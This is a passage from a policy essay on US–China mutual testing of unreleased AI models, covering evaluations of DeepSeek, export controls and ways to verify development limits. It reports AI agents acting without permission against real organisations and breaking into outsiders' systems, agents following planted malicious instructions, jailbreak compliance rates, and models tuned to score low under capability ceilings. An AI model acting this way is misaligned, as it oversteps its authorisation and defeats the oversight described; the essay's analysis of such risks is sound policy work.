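The security results were more striking. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This vulnerability in agents matters a good deal to a business that wants to use the model. The weak safeguards matter less for the spread of dangerous abilities, since anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

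The second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in May 2026, shortly before the pause in publication. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. The institute's results on individual tests help explain the difference.

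| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Moving software to another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek scored well below the American models on the first three tests and close to them on the last three, which are well known or already have scores near the maximum. The abstract puzzles and the programming task are not public, so developers could not easily train for them. This favours the American estimate, because a model trained on similar questions can score higher than its general ability warrants.

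To combine the results, the institute adapted a method from school examinations. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chose the values that best fitted the results, with the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On its published scale, every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time.

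Some of the institute's choices make the eight-month figure less certain than it looks. It gave five subject areas equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each in DeepSeek's results. Those two tests showed some of the largest gaps, so they probably account for much of the lag. The institute also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It ran all the models in the agent tests with the same general-purpose scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but may have held some models back. It acknowledged that its scores on the software-repair test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. DeepSeek can't rerun the private tests to check the results.

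On the other hand, the institute committed to its tests before seeing the results. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The measurements seem reasonably careful, even if a different choice of tests would have produced a different number of months.

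When the 2025 results came out, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the next American evaluation to be used in the same way, and so might be reluctant to help with it. An agreement on mutual testing would probably have to specify who may announce the results and in what form.

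Consent would still let American testers see a model before its release, get the developer's help with the set-up, and test Chinese models whose weights are never published. The two evaluations of DeepSeek mainly measured who was ahead, and neither established whether a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

### Who answers when a test goes wrong

Tests have caused security incidents. In July 2026, AI agents in a British government test acted without permission against real people and organisations on the open internet, though UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm. Anthropic (2026) has described four cases in which its models got into outsiders' systems without authorisation.

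The British case involved a government tester, models from two American companies and an American software platform, and all parties cooperated. The institute notified the platform and others affected, and planned an outside review by METR. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after this incident and another.

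Responsibility for a similar incident between rivals would be much less clear. Suppose American officials were testing an unreleased Chinese model and it attacked a hospital in a third country. The Chinese developer could blame the testers for switching off the safeguards, and the testers could blame the developer for how the model behaved. The hospital's government might at first think one of the two states had attacked deliberately.

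The two sides would need to agree beforehand who stops the test, who informs the victim and who pays for the damage. They could send the first warning through their planned incident channel and keep identical logs so that neither could later alter the record. Running the test on machines with no internet connection would remove most of the danger. It would also make the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The British institute left its connection open for that reason.

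## Why China and the United States withhold models from each other

Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that in September 2026, four months after the two presidents agreed to start talks on AI, the Chinese government had still not publicly set out a clear agenda for them. Without an official account, the evidence for why China might keep American testers away from its unreleased models comes from officials' scattered remarks, Chinese scholars and the guesses of foreign analysts. The American reasons are easier to document because officials and companies have discussed them often and have acted on them.

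### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

The best-documented Chinese worry is that the United States uses safety proposals to hold China back. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. After Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, surprised Silicon Valley, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry responded with accusations of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts.

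Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, has applied this objection to testing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises Cai's view that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment and technology-review systems defined by the United States alone. But Cai listed evaluation methods and red-teaming among the things the two countries could exchange on equal terms. Tests that both countries wrote together might meet that condition, but an American offer to run American tests on Chinese models clearly would not.

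Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports further arguments from Chinese analysts. Its author has taken part in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries but does not name the analysts, so their arguments are weaker evidence than Cai's signed opinion. Some say that Washington negotiates guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation about AI safety.

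These suspicions could arise even if the United States acted in good faith. Suppose Washington sincerely wanted developers to test every very capable model before release. The reviews would slow American companies down and help Chinese ones catch up, so, as Geopolitechs points out, the United States would have a reason to press China to adopt similar reviews. Officials in Beijing would receive the same request whether the motive was safety or containment, so they would probably judge it by Washington's other actions, which in 2026 included more sanctions and export controls. Xiao suggests that each government avoid announcing new ones right before a round of talks.

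According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts also fear that American testers would use joint evaluations to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies, and perhaps on industrial or government data. They would probably consider an inspection of weights, training data and code unacceptable. That would leave room for a test in which Americans only send questions to a Chinese model, but analysts doubt that anyone could verify much without the fuller inspection.

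Former American officials have given them some reason for this fear. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the talks in July 2026 by asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reported.

China may soon have its own legal barriers to sharing models. Two ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say that they want to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that normal international exchanges could continue. Depending on the final rules, a Chinese developer might need official permission to let foreign testers study an unreleased model.

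The idea that openness harms the weaker side more comes mainly from outsiders. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied the prospects for AI talks while at the research group GovAI, draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing to match the United States instead of negotiating from a weaker position. This is an inference about Chinese motives, not something a Chinese official has said about AI testing.

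Which side openness hurts more depends on whether testers learn only how well a model performs or also how it works. Washington could use test scores to judge how far behind the Chinese models are, and therefore how much pressure it can risk applying. But the leading side has techniques worth copying, so it may lose more if testers learn how a model works.

The gap has also been shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks in October 2026, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Those figures probably understate the difference, since many benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models well. Still, if China's leaders expect to catch up soon, they have a reason to delay any test that would show Chinese models are behind.

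According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers also worry that American commitments don't last. Congress or a new president could undo an agreement and then use China's disclosures as evidence that China had broken the rules. This is a better argument against testing than against limits, because China could stop observing a limit that Washington abandoned, but it could not take back what American testers had already learned.

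Finally, some in China dislike the idea of the two countries settling AI governance between themselves. Cai argues that developing countries must be included. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and its 29 member countries include no major Western democracies. Beijing might more readily accept foreign testers from such a body, but Washington would be unlikely to trust their results.

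None of this shows that China has firmly decided to refuse. Xiao thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods and on what developers should test before deployment, and would like a joint technical working group to meet regularly. But Xiao does not propose that either country hand over an unreleased model.

### Who would do the testing in China

Unlike the United States, China already has a compulsory review for new models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires generative AI services to clear its filing and registration system and developers of large foundation models to undergo security assessments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the main clearance mechanism for such services.

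The American government would learn little about a model's dangerous capabilities from a clearance by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator is responsible for online information, public opinion, algorithms and data, and does not specialise in the risks of frontier models. A model could meet all of the regulator's requirements on political content and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

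Several Chinese institutes know more about those risks. Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing them in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also work on them. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers hacking, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The framework also grades risks, which could give the two governments a starting point for agreeing on terms.

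Chinese institutions unveiled the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Of the Chinese bodies, it sounds most like a counterpart to the American institute, but it is a network rather than a government agency. Its members include Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy and an institute at Tsinghua. Some members test models, but the association does not, and it has no power to stop a release or to negotiate for China.

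The Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test models are not the people with the authority to make decisions. It finds a similar gap in the United States.

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a model for release | The CAC, mainly through filing and security assessments | No licensing agency, though the government has used requests and export controls |
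| Testing for dangerous abilities | Several institutes with no power over releases | The institute at the Commerce Department, the NSA and national laboratories |
| Testing in classified facilities | Technical institutes seem to lack the necessary links to security agencies | The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 |
| Talking to the other government | Foreign and commerce ministries, with little technical capacity | The Treasury, with a small staff for AI |

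For biological and nuclear tests, American government laboratories already have secure rooms, cleared staff and some experience testing whether a company's model can help with nuclear weapons. If China has no equivalent, American officials would have to trust a civilian Chinese institute with questions they normally classify.

The Beijing Academy would also be an awkward partner because it is on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at the testing institute, have so far not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

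I think China's lack of a single tester explains delay better than reluctance, because its leaders could appoint an institute and give it the necessary authority if they wanted mutual testing. The Asia Society thinks that talks with Washington might push China to concentrate testing in a few empowered members of CnAISDA, but expects the wider process to take at least one to two years. An arrangement that required a fully formed Chinese counterpart from the start would therefore be long delayed.

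### What secrecy protects when the weights will be public

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models. American testers can then study the models without asking anyone, as they have with DeepSeek's. So it isn't obvious what a Chinese developer gains by refusing a test a few weeks before release.

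Withholding a model until launch would keep competitors from learning how good it is and bringing forward their own releases in response. This surprise has some commercial value, but the value disappears within weeks, and confidentiality rules for testers could protect most of it.

A broad inspection of a Chinese company could also expose things it never intends to publish, such as its training data, its code and any more capable models it keeps for its own use, which is a good reason to refuse one. Secrecy is a fairly poor reason to refuse a narrow test of a model the company is about to give away, because testers who only sent questions to the model wouldn't see any of these things.

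A narrow test would threaten the developer's freedom to publish. Suppose American testers found, ten days before the release of a Chinese open-weight model, that it could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Their report would put heavy pressure on the developer and the Chinese government to delay the release or keep the weights private. If the testers reported the same finding after the release, they could only complain, because nobody could undo it.

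Open weights are central to China's strategy for spreading its models at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander think that China would see American pressure to restrict open weights as an attempt to use safety talks to make it less competitive. Cai likewise warns against using security as an all-purpose reason to treat open-source models as threats. Neither source directly applies this concern to pre-release tests, but it seems to me the most plausible reason for a Chinese developer to refuse one.

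Chinese officials can also point to benefits of open models. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the platform's staff first tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open model from China, as Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council. The incident shows that delaying a model's release can hurt defenders, though it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish.

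Testing a Chinese open-weight model before release would teach American testers little that they couldn't learn afterward, but it would give them their only chance to report a danger before the weights spread and can no longer be recalled. Beijing is thus most likely to refuse a pre-release test because of the same features that make it most valuable to Washington.

### Claude Mythos and the June export order

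On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could protect their systems against the attacks such a model made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of them was Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, but they do not name the think tank or describe what it wanted to do with the model.

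The refusal is understandable. In May, Geopolitechs reported that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched or not yet publicly disclosed. Anyone with unrestricted access to the model might find the same flaws and attack American systems. But the refusal also left defenders at Chinese hospitals and banks, which presumably run some of the same software, without a tool that their counterparts in 15 other countries could use.

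The episode is better evidence of the politics surrounding access than of unwillingness to accept mutual evaluation. The request came from a think tank, not a government tester, and included no offer of access to Chinese models in return, at least in MacCarthy and Schonander's account. Using a model to look for flaws is also different from running an agreed test on it in a closed room. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that granting it is now "politically radioactive" in the United States. They would keep the subject out of the talks.

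On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The Asia Society reports that officials feared foreign adversaries and others would bypass the safeguards, and that the order applied to "foreign nationals" in general. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

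The order meant that the American government, as well as the company, could block foreign testing. Under a rule like the one on Mythos 5, a company that wanted to admit Chinese testers would first need the government's permission. The government had also shown that it could impose such a rule within days, on a model that was already public and had safeguards. It did back down on the safer version, which suggests that a mutual test would have a better chance if it began with a model whose riskiest abilities the developer had blocked. Testing such a model would reveal much less about those abilities, however.

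The Asia Society thinks the order may also have encouraged foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot withdraw.

### American fears of copying and of falling behind

On 8 September 2026, three American government agencies, including the NSA, also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

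A short, secure test would reveal very little that could help someone copy a model, since the testers could leave with only a score. But even a safe test would be hard to defend in public, because an American president would be inviting Chinese officials to examine an unreleased model just after the NSA had linked their government to the copying of American models.

A larger fear of losing the lead underlies this. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown to improve safety but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world.

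The fear of falling behind is a more direct reason to oppose limits than to oppose testing, because a two-week test need not slow a company down much. But a good result for a Chinese model could lead American politicians to demand faster development, and a bad result for an American model could delay it without delaying its Chinese competitors. A government that cares mainly about its lead may therefore prefer not to commission the tests.

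Someone can refuse access to a particular model and still want verification in general, as Amodei does. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei proposed that countries first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments.

Each country has started to treat the other's released models as security threats. American officials have considered extra reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao. If either government already uses technical findings to justify bans, the other has good reason to ask how that government would use the results of a mutual test.

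Requests for access can also backfire. The Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers have reasonably argued that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it. In Washington, this can look like an attempt to obtain American technology. When American companies work closely with their government, officials in Beijing may conclude that the companies have become part of the American security state. A Chinese tester who asked for more access to make a result more reliable, or an American company that brought in the NSA to supervise, would tend to confirm the other side's suspicions.

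### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs reports that the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the talks' failure to mismatched delegations, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society is more critical of the American side, arguing that the channel relied on diplomats and White House staff when it needed institutions that could assess models.

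In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required no test or inspection, and neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

The next opportunity came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would start an AI dialogue, without describing its contents. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

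On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent described the goal as moving "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), although loosening them was one of Xi's main requests that week.

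China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultations give the talks a working channel with senior backing, but they are an awkward place to arrange tests. Neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry specialises in evaluating models, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the work. Unrelated crises have often ended talks between the two countries. China suspended climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

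Trump was less enthusiastic than Bessent about where the talks might lead. On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi said later that day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The following day, Xinhua's report on the planned dialogue and incident channel mentioned another round of talks in November but did not mention testing.

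An incident channel requires much less of either government than a test does. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need not trust each other first, only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. But the channel may not work when needed. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

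Pre-release testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent mentioned exchanging best practices. This was a change from September, but Bessent was speaking before the talks and describing what the United States expected. A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

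Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the China–US AI dialogue as due that month. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri identified the obstacle as an attitude in the United States that had become government policy. The presidents also plan to meet in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That meeting would give officials another chance to discuss the subject.

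### What 13 experts thought was feasible

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel asked 13 people which AI safety topics the two governments could usefully discuss. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six had taken part in Track II talks on AI safety, which bring together experts who don't formally represent their governments. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks.

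Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

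When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI models help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel says the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. This somewhat supports starting with a biological test. The result for software flaws is harder to apply to testing, because two governments could share a fix without sharing the model that found the flaw. Models that are good at finding flaws are also the ones Washington has guarded most closely.

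The poll is too small to rank the topics with confidence. If 1 is 0% and 5 is 100%, one former official who changed an answer from 2 to 4 would move that group's average by about 7 percentage points. Kimmel also chose the participants from professional contacts and their referrals, so they may share experiences and opinions that a wider group would not. The group of former officials included no Chinese officials, whose judgement of what Beijing would accept matters at least as much.

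The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret. Former negotiators have seen agreements collapse, such as the 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, so they may have a more realistic view of the politics. But they may be judging AI by past disputes in which the two countries had less to gain from cooperating. The Track II participants know more about AI safety, but they chose to spend their time on dialogue, so they presumably think it can work.

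A high score for a topic is a judgement about talks between governments. Officials can discuss biological risks without a company having to give outsiders access to its next model.

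## Which development limits test results could check

If American and Chinese testers got access to each other's unreleased models, their results would help check some development limits much more than others. A test shows what one model did on one occasion, but several kinds of limit restrict earlier activity, such as a training run, or activity in data centres that the testers never visit.

| Limit | What a test of the submitted model shows about compliance | Other evidence needed |
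|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Much, provided the company releases the same model | Version records; repeat tests on the public service |
| Capability ceiling | Something, because a high score shows a breach but a low score proves little | Records of internal models; staff interviews; whistleblowers |
| Compute cap | Little | Chip counts; training records; inspections of data centres |
| Pause | Little | Monitoring of chips and electricity; inspections; whistleblowers |
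| Any of these, broken with an undeclared model | Nothing | Chip counts; intelligence; surprise inspections; whistleblowers |

### Conditions for release and capability ceilings

Testing is best suited to checking conditions for release, because they apply to the model the testers have. Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, unless safeguards reliably block that help. Testers can check both parts of the rule by measuring the help with the safeguards off, then switching them on and trying to get past them. They still need proof that the company releases the version they tested.

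But a rule about release takes effect only late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before its release.

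Companies keep stronger models for themselves than they release. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The public models had gained 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the internal model was three or four months ahead. A company could keep every promise about releases while using such a model in its own research.

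A capability ceiling restricts what a company may build, so it would also cover the internal model. If a submitted model scores above the ceiling, the testers have found a breach. If it scores below, they still have to consider the ways a capable model can score low, and whether the company has a more capable model that it didn't submit.

The two governments would also have to choose whether to measure a single danger, such as hacking, or general capability. For general capability, the obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it by fitting one ability score per model to the results of about 40 benchmarks, much as the American institute did with DeepSeek. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Under a ceiling, a developer would want to tune its model to score lower.

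Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and built it from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the group, notes that the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable. A foreign government couldn't reproduce a score from benchmarks it has never seen, so rivals that agreed on a ceiling would need benchmarks that both sides hold.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

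An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence from a clean result can be. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that a Chinese developer has built a model above an agreed threshold. Their test detects such a model 70% of the time and never gives a false positive. They also think there is a 60% chance that a developer with such a model would submit it rather than a weaker one.

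If the developer has crossed the threshold, the test catches it with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it gets a clean result 58% of the time. A developer that hasn't crossed always gets one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer has crossed, given a clean result, is

(0.30 × 0.58) / (0.30 × 0.58 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.174 / 0.874 ≈ 0.20

After weeks of negotiation and testing, suspicion has fallen from 30% to about 20%. The same calculation with other assumptions gives the following.

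| Assumption | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| As above | 20% |
| The testers are certain they have the right model | 11% |
| The test never misses, but the right model arrives only 60% of the time | 15% |
| The test misses 30%, and the right model arrives only 20% of the time | 27% |

In this example, proving which model the testers have helps more than perfecting the test. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because if the developer submits the same weak substitute every time, suspicion will still be about 15% no matter how many results are clean.

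The 60% applies only to a developer that has already crossed the threshold and is not a measure of how honest the other side usually is. That developer has the most reason to send something else, so the bottom row of the table may be closer to what two rivals would face.

A positive result is much more informative. If the test never gives false alarms, one positive result proves that the model is above the threshold. If the test instead flagged 5% of models below the threshold, a positive result would raise the probability that the model is above it to about 79%. That would justify a second test, though a government might hesitate to make a public accusation with a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

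### Compute caps and pauses

A tester can't tell from a model's scores how much computing power its training took. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train one year might take less than 2 × 10^25 the next, and its answers would look much the same.

Outsiders have guessed training compute badly. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many far fewer. A cap of 10^26 operations on each training run would not have restricted most of these models. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

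To check a compute cap, inspectors would need to see the training records or count the chips. Anthropic treats information about compute and training as too sensitive to publish. Counting chips requires less trust. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them working for 90 days. An inspector would have a fair chance of noticing that many chips.

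But the number of chips needed falls quickly. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,200 of the same chips. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years a developer could match the original model with about 900. Chip counts would become steadily less useful for catching one forbidden model, but they would still constrain the overall scale of a country's AI research, since developers also use enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (the reward-based part of shaping).

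A pause is even harder to check with tests, because a test doesn't show when a developer trained a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anyone who tested Anthropic's existing models during those weeks would get the same scores whether or not the company was pretraining the next one.

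Testing could help a little if it began before the pause. Both sides could examine each other's best declared models on the first day and keep the results. If a company released a far stronger system within days of the pause ending, the other side would have reason to ask when the company had done the work. But the company might answer that it had only found a better scaffold for the old model.

Amodei has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new internal model before using it to develop more capable AI. This rule limits how employees use a model, so the relevant evidence is the company's usage logs.

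It is also unclear whether companies make claims precise enough for anyone to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk about verifying commitments to slow down. Companies don't usually make standardised statements about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A promise not to start a training run before a certain date is at least clear, but inspectors would have nothing definite to look for if a company promised to wait until a model is "understood".

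### Models that nobody declares

In the worked example, the developer might substitute a weaker model for the one it promised. It might also submit the promised model but train another one elsewhere, which would not be tested.

Finding the second model means looking for what a developer needs to build one. Large data centres draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so intelligence agencies can look for them from outside. Inspectors can compare the chips a country has bought or made with the chips it has declared. Both methods work best against large projects, and a few thousand chips spread among ordinary cloud services would be much harder to find. An inspector who found them would also have to determine whether they were training a model or serving customers.

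Whistleblowers matter because developers can't easily keep staff from knowing what they are working on. A single engineer could reveal a hidden model that thousands of test questions would miss. But an engineer in either country who told the rival government would risk prosecution as a spy. An agreement would probably need a lawful way for staff to report to a joint body, which neither government would find easy to accept.

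### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI also published its own losses for the first time, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

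The loss depends on the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code and found a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

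Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A lower loss means a better model, so a limit on loss would be a minimum. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit.

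Loss is appealing partly because it doesn't saturate the way tests do. It summarizes broad ability in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI already had an internal model at 0.732 in November. That was 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, and another drop of the same size would bring loss to 0.703.

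Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Like Pachocki, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, and they didn't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These are most of the things negotiators would need to settle in a deal between rival states.

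### Kaplan's reply

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own losses on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. These are some of the figures from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them. The index is Anthropic's own.

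| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
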